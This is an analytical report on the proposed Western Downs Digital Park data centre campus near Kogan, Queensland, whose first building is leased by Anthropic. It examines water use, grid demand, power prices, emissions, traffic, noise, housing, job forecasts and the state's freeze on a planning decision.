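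Toowoomba Regional Council, which borders the Western Downs to the east, is trying to set rules for data centres before it receives applications. On 18 August, its councillors voted unanimously to draft a policy by February 2027 that would ban data centres on its water network from using drinking water in their operations. W.Media's *Queensland council moves to protect drinking water as data centre enquiries mount* (2026) reports that the council was getting about two enquiries a week from data centre developers, and that long droughts in the region had influenced its approach.

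The deputy mayor, Rebecca Vonhoff, said that without a policy the council would be in a weak legal position to make developers use recycled water. She stressed that the plan was not a ban on data centres and that some large operators had welcomed the clarity.

Toowoomba's proposed policy would not apply at Kogan, which is in the Western Downs council area. A similar rule there would make little difference to the project as proposed, because Zerra DC does not plan to run the data centres on town water. Toowoomba's proposal also covers only the operation of data centres, so a copy of it might still let a developer truck in drinking water for construction and for filling the cooling loops, when the Kogan project would need the most drinking water.

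## Electricity supply, prices and emissions

In September, Liza Balmain also asked exactly how the project would get its power. People worry that the grid may not have enough electricity to spare, that households may pay more for theirs, or that coal and gas stations may burn more fuel. How bad each problem would be depends on the size of the campus, and the largest published figure for that is more than twice the smallest.

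### Which size to use

The figures of 1.44 GW for four buildings and 2.16 GW for six conflict, and w.media found a third in HDR's engineering report, a total demand of 3.24 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) for the six buildings. This total covers the IT load, cooling, electrical losses and everything else on the site.

Gigawatts (GW) measure the rate at which a site uses energy, while gigavolt-amperes (GVA) measure voltage multiplied by current, which determines how big the cables and transformers have to be. In an alternating-current system, some of the current may deliver no net energy, so the figure in gigawatts is the same or lower. At a large, well-run site it is usually at least 90% of the GVA figure, so 3.24 GVA probably means about 3 GW.

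Even that probably overstates what six buildings would use. The substation for the first building has a planned rating of 540 megavolt-amperes, and six of those would total exactly 3.24 GVA. So the figure looks like the combined capacity of the substations, which engineers normally size with a margin for hot days and equipment failures.

Four of those substations would total 2.16 GVA, which coincidentally matches the six-building IT load of 2.16 GW and may have added to the confusion. MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) gives a peak capacity of 2.16 GW "across four 360 MW data halls", although four times 360 MW is 1.44 GW. Its estimate of up to 47 gigawatt-hours a day is more sensible, because that equals a constant 1.96 GW, which four buildings could plausibly use once cooling is included.

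The discrepancy was still causing errors three months after w.media pointed it out. On 30 November, the day of the MacroBusiness article, *State tells council to pause decision on Western Downs Digital Park* (Howland, 2026) gave the maximum demand as 3.24 GW, reporting gigavolt-amperes as gigawatts.

The council is deciding on four buildings, so demand is best estimated from their 1.44 GW plus an allowance for cooling and losses. An allowance of 30% is reasonable for a large air-cooled data centre in a warm climate, which gives a total of about 1.87 GW.

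| Assumption | Constant load | Electricity in a year | Equivalent homes, at 4.7 MWh each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four buildings, computers only | 1.44 GW | 12.6 TWh | 2.7 million |
| Four buildings, with 30% for cooling and losses | 1.87 GW | 16.4 TWh | 3.5 million |
| Six buildings, computers only | 2.16 GW | 18.9 TWh | 4.0 million |
| Six buildings, treating 3.24 GVA as 3.24 GW | 3.24 GW | 28.4 TWh | 6.0 million |

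A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours (MWh). Every row is based on the campus running at full load all year, which real data centres rarely do. At 80% of full load, four buildings would use about 13 TWh a year.

Joe Rafalowicz of Greenpeace told Howland that the data centre would use more energy than six million homes. His figure matches the last row, so it seems to assume two buildings outside the main proposal and substations running at their full rating day and night. It also assumes homes that use fairly little electricity. The Climate Council's national comparisons imply nearly 7 MWh per home, which would reduce the figure to about four million.

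A more accurate estimate is that the four buildings would use as much electricity as 2 million to 3.5 million homes, fewer than Greenpeace claimed. Queensland has only a little over 2 million homes, so this smaller estimate would still have supported Greenpeace's point.

The Climate Council's *Seizing the opportunity to do data centres right* has the same problem. It puts the project's potential demand at 3.24 GW, over three times that of the Tomago aluminium smelter, Australia's largest electricity user. Four buildings would use about twice as much as Tomago.

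### Whether the grid could supply it

At full power the campus would add about 17% to Queensland's highest demand in recent summers, which has been around 11 GW. Its share of the state's yearly electricity would be larger, because a data centre keeps running at night when most other demand falls. This helps to explain why MacroBusiness puts the campus at a quarter of Queensland's electricity, while analysts in *Bowen test* (Hannam, 2026) put it at up to a fifth of the state's grid. Both figures are plausible for four buildings.

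The site has unusually good access to the electricity grid. The nearby Braemar substation operates at 275 and 330 kilovolts, and w.media reports that the campus would have its own switching stations at both voltages. Zerra DC would need far less new transmission line than at most rural sites.

A substation only passes electricity on, and the power stations nearby already have customers. The four gas-fired power stations close to the site have a combined capacity of roughly 1.7 GW, and the coal-fired Kogan Creek station adds about 0.75 GW. At full power the campus could use everything the gas-fired stations produce, and other generators would then have to replace that electricity for the rest of Queensland.

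Electricity supply would be tightest on hot evenings, when solar output disappears at sunset while air conditioners are still running and the cooling equipment at Kogan would be using a lot of power. A grid can run short for a few hours in January even if it has plenty of electricity over the year.

Large data centres can also disrupt the grid by suddenly disconnecting from it. If the grid's voltage dips, they switch to batteries within a fraction of a second. Four buildings doing this together would remove nearly 2 GW of demand almost at once, which can unbalance the grid much as the sudden loss of a power station does. Even with planning permission from the council, the campus would have to satisfy Powerlink, the state-owned company that runs Queensland's transmission lines, on such risks before it could be connected.

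The campus would be built in stages, and the grid could probably supply the first building more easily than the whole campus. That building, which Anthropic has leased, would need about 470 MW including cooling, or 4% of Queensland's peak demand. An approval that tied each later building to a firm supply agreement would deal with much of the uncertainty.

Kogan would also be competing with other projects. The Climate Council cites forecasts by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the eastern grid, that data centres' share of the grid's demand will grow from 3% in 2025-26 to 13% in 2036. A year earlier, AEMO had not expected them to use that much until 2050. Developers have proposed at least 225 more data centres, but the Climate Council does not expect all of them to go ahead.

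### On-site gas

Zerra DC could generate its own electricity as well as using nearby generators and the grid. Howland reported at the end of November that the company had not ruled out building gas-fired generation on the site. The application, as w.media describes it, does not include a large gas power station, so one would probably need further permission.

On-site gas generation would reduce demand on the electricity grid, but supplying 16.4 TWh a year would take roughly 120 to 170 petajoules of gas, depending on the efficiency of the turbines. Excluding exports, eastern Australia uses only about 500 petajoules a year across its homes, factories and power stations. Demand on that scale could easily raise gas prices, which often determine the price of electricity.

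On-site gas could not run the first building in 2027 unless Zerra DC already has equipment on order or can use smaller engines. The Climate Council says that buyers of new gas turbines face waits of five years or more. The council campaigns against gas, but long waits for turbines are well known in the industry.

### What could happen to power prices

In the eastern wholesale market, generators offer to sell electricity at prices they choose. AEMO accepts the cheapest offers first, and the most expensive offer it needs in each state generally sets the price that all the state's generators receive. When a big new load is added, AEMO has to accept more expensive offers, so everyone who buys wholesale power pays more, and retailers eventually pass the increase on to their customers. Because the price applies across the state, this affects a household in Brisbane as much as one in Dalby.

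The effect can be small when there is electricity to spare. Queensland has so much solar power that wholesale prices around midday often fall to zero or below, and some solar farms switch off because there is no demand for their output. *Getting the balance right*, from the government-owned Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC), points out that a data centre with steady demand could use some of that power. But it would still need power in the evening, when gas is often the most expensive generator running.

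A large new customer can lower other users' bills by paying part of the network charges. Poles and wires cost about the same however much electricity they carry, so other users pay less when a new customer contributes. This works only if the grid has spare capacity. Bills rise if the grid company has to build new lines for the customer and other users pay for them.

The best-known price estimates come from modelling by the consultancy Baringa for the CEFC, announced in the CEFC's *Data centre boom to reshape Australia’s energy future* (2025). According to the Climate Council, the modelling shows that without new renewables and storage to match data centre growth, average wholesale prices across the eastern grid will be more than 20% higher by 2035. The Climate Council's *Queensland Government would raise power prices and pollution with data centre gamble* gives a figure of 14% for Queensland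 alone.

Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, because wholesale prices make up only around 40% of a typical bill. A 14% wholesale rise would add between 5% and 6%, or about A$110 a year to a bill of A$2,000, which is a real cost for a poor household.

The 14% is also the effect of data centre growth across the whole eastern grid, mostly in Sydney and Melbourne, so it is a poor guide to the effect of this project alone. Baringa did the work in 2025 with older demand forecasts, before Zerra DC lodged its application. A single campus using about a quarter of Queensland's electricity could raise the state's prices by more than 14% if it added no new supply. I would not put much weight on any precise number until someone models the Kogan campus itself.

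New supply makes the biggest difference to prices. The Climate Council says matching data centres with new renewables would greatly reduce the price increases, and that storage would limit them further by replacing gas in the evenings. Timing also matters, because a wind farm that opens three years after the data centre would not lower prices in the meantime.

Edis (2026) gives a more extreme warning in *The Queensland LNP plan for coal-powered data centres* (the LNP is the state's governing party). He argues that if data centres do not pay for new renewables and storage, the public could end up funding new coal power at A$20 billion a time. His argument is about where state policy might lead. The Kogan application relies on existing generators and the grid, so the A$20 billion is not a cost of this project.

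### How much carbon dioxide

The Climate Council said in September that the facility would add 6.6 million tonnes of emissions a year and use three times as much power as Brisbane's 1.4 million residents, according to AAP. In November, its report *Pollution Pipeline* (2026), written with the Carbon Zero Initiative, put the figure at 8.3 million tonnes, more than the Stanwell coal station in central Queensland emits.

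The September claims are plausible, and both are consistent with electricity use of about 10 TWh a year, which is what 1.44 GW of computers would need at about 80% of full power. If a typical Brisbane household has 2.5 people and uses 6 MWh a year, the city's residents use about 3.4 TWh, and three times that is about 10 TWh. Queensland's grid currently emits roughly two-thirds of a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, so 10 TWh would produce about 6.7 million tonnes. Cooling could make the true figures higher.

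The Conversation estimates that a coal plant producing a constant 1 GW would emit about 6.3 million tonnes a year. If coal supplied all 1.87 GW of the campus's demand, emissions would be nearly 12 million tonnes a year, so 6.6 million tonnes is well short of the worst case.

The November estimate is a quarter higher, although the project had not grown. It matches a constant load of 1.44 GW on Queensland's current mix of power stations or, less likely, 3.24 GW on a much cleaner grid. The nine proposals in *Pollution Pipeline* would together take a little over 50 TWh a year from the grid and emit 39.7 million tonnes. At a constant 3.24 GW, Kogan would use 28.4 TWh, more than half of that electricity, but produce only a fifth of the emissions. That would be strange in a state that burns so much coal, so the Climate Council's emissions figure probably does not depend on the inflated size, although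 its comparison with Tomago does.

Whether anyone builds new clean power for the campus matters far more. The estimate of 8.3 million tonnes in 2035 assumes that nobody does. It is a useful warning about not requiring new clean power, but it is not a forecast of what this project will emit. Howland left out that assumption when she wrote that the Climate Council had ranked the project as the country's most polluting data centre proposal.

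The comparison with Stanwell is also loose. Stanwell's figure is the station's own reported emissions for 2024-25, whereas most of the data centre's emissions would come from power stations elsewhere, in a later year when the grid should be quite different. The Climate Council describes such comparisons as "illustrative only".

Burning gas on the site to generate 16.4 TWh a year would release roughly 6 to 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually, about the same as the Climate Council's estimates for grid power. This range excludes methane that leaks from wells and pipes.

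The industry rejects this way of counting. According to Information Age's *Energy vampires*, Belinda Dennett, chief executive of the lobby group Data Centres Australia, responded to a separate report on data centre emissions by saying that the same logic would count against electric cars and household electrification. She argued that without data centres, companies would run less efficient computers in their own basements.

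Electric cars and heat pumps add to electricity demand but replace petrol and gas, and some data centres similarly replace office computers. A campus for running AI models mostly meets new demand, so Dennett's argument is weaker at Kogan. However, the emissions come from how Australia generates electricity, and a cleaner grid would cut them without stopping anyone from building data centres.

Chris Briggs of the Institute for Sustainable Futures, a university research centre, said in The Queenslander's *Dirty data* (2026) that data centres could reverse the clean-up of Australia's power system or, "if it's done right", speed it up.

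### What the companies have promised

Zerra DC is reportedly expected to contract for renewable power and pay for its own grid connection. Both measures would help, but neither expectation is as firm as a signed commitment, and each measure leaves an important issue unaddressed.

A contract for renewable power cuts emissions only if it leads someone to build new renewable generation. If Zerra DC bought the output of an existing wind farm, the farm's other customers would have to get their electricity elsewhere. Matching the full campus's electricity use with new wind farms would take about 5.3 GW of capacity. Even the first building would need about 1.3 GW, nearly one and a half times the capacity of MacIntyre, a very large wind farm in southern Queensland. The campus would also need storage or other backup for windless nights.

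Paying for the campus's grid connection would cover only the equipment between the campus and the Braemar substation. If the extra load also meant strengthening lines hundreds of kilometres away, other electricity users might share that bill. The industry lobby says that data centres already pay 100% of their network costs, according to Benalla Ensign's *Fear data centres leaving energy transition worse off*. The federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, evidently does not think that the present rules guarantee this. He has asked for two rule changes to make data centres pay the network costs that they "cause or accelerate", according to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026).

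Before a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 18 February, a briefing by the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) recommended asking whether the company would make the same commitments in Australia as it had in the United States. Those commitments concerned the cost of grid infrastructure, "net-new" power generation (power stations that would not otherwise exist) and reducing strain on the grid.

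Anthropic's existing promise to align with the government's expectations for data centres is more general, and its worth depends on what those expectations turn out to be. Anthropic is also a tenant in only one of the four buildings, so a promise about its own power use would not automatically cover the other three.

### The deal on coal and gas

The federal government wants to require data centres to fund new generation to meet the demand they create, so that they do not compete with households for existing supply, according to The Next Web's *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules*. Officials call this "causer pays". Large centres would buy power from newly built renewable projects.

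On 28 July Australia's energy ministers agreed to develop the rules despite objections from Queensland and the Northern Territory, according to Argus' *Australian data centre green push on despite opposition* (2026). Renew Economy's *Data giant says its happy with renewable mandate* reports that Queensland dissented from the ministers' entire joint statement, and that it had promised almost A$2 billion of public money for coal and gas the year before. The state owns coal-fired power stations, including Kogan Creek, so it would profit from selling their electricity to data centres.

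In August the prime minister met state and territory leaders in national cabinet, and the result looked like a concession. Press reports described an exemption that would let Queensland and the Northern Territory power data centres with coal and gas. Dan Tehan, a federal opposition politician, presented it as a defeat for the government in *Albanese and Bowen rolled over renewables-only data centre plan*, and said that Queensland would be free to take a "technology-neutral" approach.

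Bowen denied any carve-out. In Country News' *No carve out*, he says that a state wanting to use something other than renewables has to prove it would be cheaper. The Australian Energy Regulator would assess the evidence, and the federal government would make the decision. The data centres would also need their own power supply, which must not push up energy prices.

Both sides claimed success after the leaders' statement. The Grattan Institute, a think tank, concluded that the statement was "carefully worded to allow every first minister to claim a win" and gave little clarity about the rules. *Queensland insists it will power data centres with coal and gas* (Hannam, 2026) reported on 23 September that Queensland's premier was still "firm" on using those fuels.

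Rafalowicz goes too far when he says that Queensland has a "free pass" to use coal and gas. According to Bowen, the state can apply for permission to use them. The conditions could be strict or quite easy to meet, depending on how the regulator calculates costs. Power from an old coal station that the state has already paid for may look cheaper than power from a new wind farm with batteries. It will look much more expensive if the regulator counts the cost of keeping the station open for longer or replacing it. Because the test is about price, a project could pass it and still emit millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

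It is also unclear whether the rules would cover the Kogan project. The Climate Council wants them to apply to projects already in development and to any data centre above 30 MW that starts operating after March 2026, which would cover all four buildings. A law that exempted projects with earlier approvals or contracts might not cover some of them, and would give Zerra DC a reason to get approvals or contracts sooner.

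Public consultation on the federal rules closed in early October, according to The Queenslander's *Australia should ‘roll out red carpet’ for data centres* (2026). In November AAP reported that the government expected to publish draft legislation before the end of the year. The freeze runs into 2027, so whoever decides the application may be able to read the draft first.

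## Land, roads, noise, housing and jobs

Trucks, noise and competition for housing would mostly affect people around Kogan and Dalby. Those people would also be well placed to get the jobs, which are the main local argument for the project. However, the forecast of 1,400 permanent jobs looks too high. Fewer jobs would weaken the case for the project but also reduce the pressure on housing.

### Farmland and neighbours

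The site covers 725.5 hectares, about 0.02% of the Western Downs council area, not the thousands of hectares of grazing land that Craze wrote would give way to data processing. The data centres' 195,000 square metres of floorspace would take up less than 3% of the site, even if it were all on one level. Substations, roads and the workers' village would need more land, and the operator might fence off the rest.

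Losing the feedlot would matter more to farming than losing the pasture. If each animal eats very roughly 10 kilograms of grain a day, a full feedlot of 24,000 cattle uses almost 90,000 tonnes a year. If it closed, grain growers would lose a large customer and might have to pay more to send their crops elsewhere. The loss would be much smaller if the feedlot stayed and the campus went behind it, where Whiteman placed the site.

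Farm groups have been cautious about data centres in general. Hamish McIntyre, president of the National Farmers' Federation, told Grain Central that plans to use productive farmland for them "must be assessed carefully" for their effects on food production, water and energy. AgForce Queensland, the state farm lobby, had not yet adopted a policy.

The zoning helps Zerra DC. Western Downs Regional Council's *Part 3 Strategic plan* (2019), which guides its planning decisions, directs industries that need to be kept away from homes to a few special industrial areas, including Kogan East. The plan also protects the region's best cropping land, known as Class A and B. Press accounts of the application do not give the site's soil class, but a feedlot does not need good soil, and a site beside several power stations suits heavy industry better than open cropping country does.

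However, the plan lists high-impact industry, special industry and renewable energy as the uses for these areas, while WDDP applied to build "research and technology industry", so objectors could argue that the project does not fit the zone. If the council agreed, the plan would require WDDP to show an "overriding community need" and explain why a more suitable zone would not work. WDDP could reasonably argue that a large campus full of electrical equipment belongs there, but the zoning does not settle whether it does.

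The site's best-known neighbours are power stations, but people also live in the area. Western Downs Regional Council says in the plan that it would not support making or storing explosives at Kogan East, because the industrial area is next to urban-zoned land. That land is presumably the small township of Kogan. Press accounts do not give the distance from the proposed buildings to the nearest home, which the council would need to judge the noise.

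### Traffic

Objectors worry that construction traffic will damage the roads. According to w.media, the application forecasts about 200 light-vehicle and 230 heavy-vehicle movements a day at the peak of construction. Some heavy vehicles would carry oversized loads such as transformers and cranes. A movement is normally a trip in one direction, so 230 movements would mean about 115 trucks arriving and leaving each day, or one truck passing roughly every three minutes over a 12-hour day.

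The trucks would do nearly all the road damage. Engineers commonly assume that road wear increases with about the fourth power of the weight on an axle, so an axle carrying ten times as much weight does about 10,000 times as much damage. The main access would be from Dalby-Kogan Road, one of the routes the council says in its strategic plan that it will keep safe and efficient. Trucks from Brisbane would probably also pass through Dalby, since the plan only proposes investigating a highway bypass of the town in future.

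The forecast may leave out some trips. If tankers brought all the construction water, they would make about 34 movements a day at the peak, and it is unclear whether the forecast of 230 includes them. The concrete plant on the site would save trips by mixer trucks, but sand, gravel and cement would still have to come by road.

Rail could carry some of the bulk materials. The transport assessment mentions a private siding in Dalby, about 35 kilometres from the site, but using it would depend on a commercial agreement. It would also do little to reduce truck traffic on Dalby-Kogan Road, because trucks would still have to carry the materials from the siding to Kogan.

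The low number of light vehicles depends on the workers' village. If 1,500 workers each drove from Dalby, they would make 3,000 vehicle movements a day instead of 200. The council could therefore require the developer to provide the village and survey the road before starting the main works, and to pay for any damage to the road.

The application forecasts about 120 vehicle movements a day once the campus is complete: 86 by light vehicles, four by buses and 30 by heavy vehicles. This increase would be modest, and perhaps smaller if the feedlot closed, since delivering grain for 24,000 cattle takes about 12 truck movements a day.

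This traffic forecast is hard to reconcile with 1,400 permanent jobs on the site. It includes 43 cars and two buses arriving each day, which would carry fewer than 200 people with two in every car and 50 on each bus. A site that runs day and night might have only half its staff on duty on any given day, but that would still be 700 people.

The traffic and jobs forecasts may disagree because the traffic forecast is for a single building. Four buildings would then bring up to about 740 people a day, which would fit the jobs forecast well. But they would also generate 480 vehicle movements, more than at the peak of construction, though trucks would make up a much smaller share. w.media clearly applies the 120 movements to the completed campus, so it is at least as likely that the jobs forecast is too high. The council should ask for one staffing figure and use it to check both forecasts.

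### Noise

The campus's air cooling would reduce water use but add noise. It would need large banks of fans running day and night, working hardest in hot weather, when people nearby may have their windows open. Refrigeration compressors and transformers would add a steady hum, which can be more annoying than passing traffic at the same volume.

The developer of the Flint Hills Digital Campus, an American project, says in information published by KVOE that data centre noise comes mainly from cooling systems and backup generators. The developer puts noise inside the server halls at 70 to 95 decibels. Walls block much of that sound, so the outdoor equipment matters more to neighbours.

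AAP reports that the Kogan plans include backup generators, but not how many. Backing up a whole building would take roughly 160 typical 3 MW units. They would all run together only in a power failure, but operators test generators regularly, and with hundreds on the site, some could be tested on most days. If Zerra DC later built a gas-fired power station there, its noise could be continuous.

Press accounts of the application do not give modelled noise levels at nearby homes or the limits that would apply. A Goodman data centre planned for the Lane Cove area of Sydney offers a rough comparison. In the Cove's *Cluster Boom* (2025) reports projected levels, in decibels adjusted for human hearing, of up to 51 dB(A) by day and 35 to 38 dB(A) at night. Goodman's consultants called the daytime level noticeable but "generally not disruptive for most people" and compared the night-time level to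 a library.

The same noise level would be more noticeable in a rural area, where a still night can be quieter than 30 dB(A), although residents near Kogan may already hear the power stations. Queensland's noise policy sets a goal of an average of no more than 30 dB(A) inside homes at night, so the council needs to know the existing noise level as well as how much the campus would add.

Distance would greatly reduce the noise, because sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A building that produced 60 dB(A) at 100 metres would produce about 36 dB(A) at 1.6 kilometres, and four such buildings at that distance would together produce about 42 dB(A). If the site were square, it would be about 2.7 kilometres across, so a good layout could keep the loudest equipment more than a kilometre from the boundary. But on clear, cold nights a layer of warmer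 air can bend sound back towards the ground, so neighbours may hear it from further away.

Construction would bring different noises, from engines, reversing alarms and gravel falling into hoppers at the concrete plant. The Queensland Government's zoning guide, *High impact industry zone*, lists concrete plants alongside metal foundries, so the plant fits the area's heavy-industry zoning more easily than the data centres do. The plant should be temporary, although construction would last for years.

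Construction workers in the village would probably sleep closest to the noise. Anthropic hopes to use the first building while work on the others continues, so some workers could be living near both a building site and a working data centre. Noise limits should cover the village as well as existing homes.

### The workers' village and housing

EconoTimes lists pressure on local housing among the concerns. The workers' village would house up to 1,500 people, which matches the forecast of about 1,500 direct construction jobs. If it opened before most workers arrived and nearly all of them lived there, it would prevent much of the competition for rental homes in Dalby.

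If construction employed 2,000 people, as the mayor has suggested it could, 500 of them would need to live outside the workers' village. The crews who build the village would also need somewhere to stay before it opened. Even a hundred extra tenants can affect the rental market in a town the size of Dalby.

Housing workers separately fits one of Western Downs Regional Council's aims. In its strategic plan, the council warns that poorer residents can struggle to afford housing when temporary workers move into ordinary homes. The region has experienced similar pressure, and the plan lists housing shortages and changing house prices among the possible effects of mining and gas projects.

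But the plan also says that large workers' villages should mostly be in Dalby, Chinchilla or Miles, and that housing should stay out of industrial areas. It makes an exception for uses that directly support industry, and a temporary village might qualify. A village in Dalby would bring more customers to the town's shops, but up to 1,500 people would have to travel to and from Kogan every working day.

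Even workers who lived at Kogan would sometimes need Dalby's doctors, hospital and police. A full village would hold about 12% as many people as Dalby's water system serves. The plans include recreation and other amenities for the workers. An on-site clinic would relieve some of the pressure on Dalby's health services.

The project could also make housing scarcer by hiring the people who build homes. Michael Roberts of the Housing Industry Association, which represents home builders, said the project would need a large workforce in a region with "a challenging shortfall" of construction workers, according to Climate Control News' *Skilled workers at a premium* (2026). His association has an interest in a larger supply of builders, but the concern is reasonable because electricians working on the project would be unavailable to wire houses in Dalby, even if they lived in the village.

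The permanent workforce could affect housing more than the construction workers. The construction village is temporary, while the council wants permanent workers to live in the region. Dalby has around 4,900 homes, based on the council's planning figure of 2.6 people per household. If half of the 1,400 permanent workers moved to the town and each needed a home, they would take up 700, or 14% of the total. With 400 permanent jobs, the same assumptions give 200 homes, or 4%.

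Some workers would already live in the region, share a home or choose another town. But if Zerra DC counts 1,400 jobs as a benefit, it should not plan housing for a much smaller workforce.

### How many jobs

Besides the 1,500 direct construction jobs and 1,400 permanent ones, the economic assessment forecasts 2,120 indirect jobs during construction and 2,100 afterwards, at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages.

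The mayor gave AAP different numbers in September. He said there could be more than 2,000 construction jobs, which may include some indirect jobs. He also said the council was "being told 1000 jobs or more" would be permanent, but the same AAP article gives that number as "up to 1000".

The permanent jobs figure equals almost one job per megawatt of IT load, which is high compared with forecasts for other projects. According to the NSW Government, the approved data centre at Marsden Park in Sydney, planned at about 500 MW, would have 265 operational jobs, or about half a job per megawatt.

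Anthropic's own plans in the United States suggest an even lower ratio. Fortune (2025) reports that the company expects about 800 permanent jobs from a US$50 billion programme of data centres. Capital Brief's *Anthropic to spend USD50b building custom AI data centres in US* says the sites will have "gigawatts" of power. If that means at least 2 GW, the sites would provide at most 0.4 permanent jobs per megawatt.

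| Project | Forecast permanent jobs | Power capacity | Jobs per MW | Jobs per A$ billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Western Downs Digital Park | 1,400 | 1,440 MW | 0.97 | 97 |
| Marsden Park, Sydney | 265 | about 500 MW | 0.5 | 85 |
| Anthropic's US programme | 800 | at least 2,000 MW | at most 0.4 | 10 |

The Kogan forecast compares better in the last column, where it is close to Marsden Park's when measured against the A$14.5 billion construction cost. The American programme has far fewer jobs for its cost, though its budget may include expensive computers. Even at the A$31.9 billion headline price, the Kogan application forecasts about four times as many jobs per dollar as Anthropic does in the United States.

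If the Kogan campus had the same staffing ratios as the other two projects, it would have at most about 580 to 760 permanent jobs. The traffic forecast implies even fewer. A remote site might need extra staff for security, water treatment and high-voltage equipment, and the assessment may include contractors who visit only occasionally. But until Zerra DC publishes a staffing plan, several hundred jobs is a better estimate than 1,400. These comparisons all rely on forecasts, and a count of staff at a working AI campus of similar size would be better evidence.

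Only the first of the four buildings has a tenant so far. It would have 350 jobs if the application's total were divided equally among the buildings, or at most about 140 to 190 at the other projects' ratios. The remaining jobs depend on Zerra DC leasing and building the other three.

Several hundred permanent jobs would be valuable in a region of about 37,000 people, especially if they were well paid and lasted for decades. How much the region gained would depend on who got them. A power station technician who moved to the data centre for higher pay would benefit, but the power station would have to find a replacement.

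The indirect jobs are less certain. Economists usually estimate them with a model that traces how spending passes from one business to another. If skilled workers are already scarce, some of the new jobs will draw people away from existing ones. Many of the indirect jobs could be in Brisbane or elsewhere in Queensland.

According to the assessment, the finished campus could add an estimated A$760 million a year to Queensland's economy. This figure is gross value added, the value of what businesses produce minus the goods and services they buy from others. It equals about A$217,000 for each of the 3,500 direct and indirect jobs. Gross value added includes profits as well as wages, so a large part of it could go to owners and investors outside the Western Downs.

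### What the companies have offered

In a joint statement reported by AAP, Zerra DC and Anthropic promised "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home". That is attractive for a region whose young people may otherwise leave for work, but AAP's report gives no local hiring target or number of apprenticeships.

In its memorandum with the Australian Government, Anthropic also says it intends to take steps to benefit local industry and will support skills development for workers. The memorandum has no legal effect, and "local" need not mean the Western Downs. Anthropic has agreed to follow a set of federal expectations, which the industry minister, Tim Ayres, dates to 23 March 2026. These include investing in local skills and workforce, according to Baxtel's *Anthropic Considers Investment in Australian Data Center Infrastructure*.

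Press accounts of the project do not report any estimate of the council rates it would pay or any offer of a community fund. Queensland councils base general rates on the value of the land without its buildings, so the campus's construction cost is a poor guide to its rates. However, a council can create a separate category for a particular type of property and charge it more. An estimate would be useful to residents because the rates could help pay for roads and services.

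Since July 2025, large wind and solar projects have needed a social impact assessment and a community benefit agreement with the council before they lodge an application, according to Western Downs Regional Council's *Communities Partnering Framework*. For other large businesses, including data centre developers, the council encourages a voluntary assessment of their effects on the community. Proposed rules on proof of community support could add requirements for data centre developers.

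Payments by renewable energy projects can be small. The Western Downs Green Power Hub, a 400 MW solar farm in the region, advertised a contribution of A$100,000 a year to a community fund. At the same rate per megawatt, the full Kogan campus would pay A$360,000 a year, or about A$10 for each resident of the Western Downs. A useful agreement would have to offer much more, and could include money for housing and training and a local hiring target.

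## What the governments decided, from welcome to freeze

In a little over ten weeks, Queensland's premier celebrated Anthropic's lease, the federal regulator found that the project needed no national assessment, and the state's planning minister ordered the council not to decide on it yet. No level of government has approved or refused the project.

### The premier and the mayor

David Crisafulli, who had met Anthropic in the United States, announced the lease in September, just after returning from a trade mission. AAP reported that he "trumpeted the deal as a major coup". AAP also called the agreement a deal with the Queensland Government, which overstates the state's part in a commercial lease.

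Three weeks earlier, The New Daily's *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres* (2026) reported that the premier was making his own bid to attract data centre investment while fighting the federal plan for clean power. He argued that the plan would drive investors away and raise power bills.

The premier's welcome had no legal effect, since the decision belonged to the council. But his deputy, Jarrod Bleijie, may now decide the application. A refusal would embarrass the premier, and if Bleijie approved it, some objectors would think the government had already decided in September.

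The mayor, Andrew Smith, was just as enthusiastic about the jobs but more careful, saying the decision could not rest on them. He had good reason to be careful, because a court can overturn a decision if councillors appear to have made up their minds before considering the evidence.

### What the federal regulator decided

On 25 November, the National Environmental Protection Agency ruled on the narrow question of whether the project (EPBC 2026/10667) was likely to have a significant impact on matters protected by national environment law. These include threatened species, migratory species, internationally important wetlands and heritage places. Howland quotes the agency as saying that such an impact was "unlikely".

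That answer is not very surprising, because land next door to a cattle feedlot and power stations probably has less wildlife habitat than the same area of intact bushland. Still, the site covers 725 hectares, which is large enough that the agency had to check.

Most of the objectors' concerns were outside the question the agency had to decide. The EPBC Act protects water resources only from large coal mines and from coal seam gas and similar gas projects. A gas company pumping groundwater near Dalby could therefore need federal approval because of the effect on water, but a data centre taking the same amount from the same aquifer would not need it for that reason. The Act also does not require approval because of a project's greenhouse gas emissions or its effect on power prices.

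Joe Rafalowicz of Greenpeace called the result "frankly absurd" because of how much energy the data centre would use. But the law did not allow the agency to order a full assessment for that reason alone.

Howland wrote that the government had "waved through" the project in "just two months". The agency took 58 days, or about 40 business days, to decide whether the project needed a full environmental assessment. That is about twice the Act's usual limit for this first decision, which has been 20 business days, although the clock can stop while the agency waits for more information. Two months would be very fast for a full assessment, which can take more than a year.

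The agency found that Zerra DC did not need approval under the EPBC Act, although Howland and AAP both described the result as an environmental approval. Federal approvals usually come with conditions, such as monitoring or protecting habitat elsewhere, whereas a plain finding that a project is not a controlled action imposes none.

The finding also applies only to the project that Zerra DC described in its referral to the agency. Sean takes the figure of 1.44 GW across four buildings from that referral. If the company later wanted to add two buildings or a large gas-fired power station, it might have to go back to the agency.

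### What the freeze does

Two days after the federal decision, Bleijie, as planning minister, published his direction to the council in an extraordinary edition of the Queensland Government Gazette.

Section 95 of the Planning Act lets the minister give directions about applications developers have already lodged, and Bleijie cited it in January 2025 when he temporarily barred decisions on three wind farms. The November direction is the same kind of order, so it almost certainly relies on section 95 too, although press reports do not name the section.

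Orders like this to a council seem to be rare. The Queensland Government's *Minister's directions and notices*, which covers November 2019 to April 2025, lists several directions to councils, mostly about their planning schemes, but none against deciding a particular application.

Bleijie said he acted to allow further assessment of the project's economic and environmental impact against the state interest, AAP reported. The direction called the project "a complex and significant project" because of its potential social, economic and environmental effects, including on electricity supply and water security.

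A project this size affects more than one council area. The Kogan campus alone would have a capacity of 1.44 GW. All of Australia's operating data centres together have about 1.6 GW, according to Reuters figures cited in *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026).

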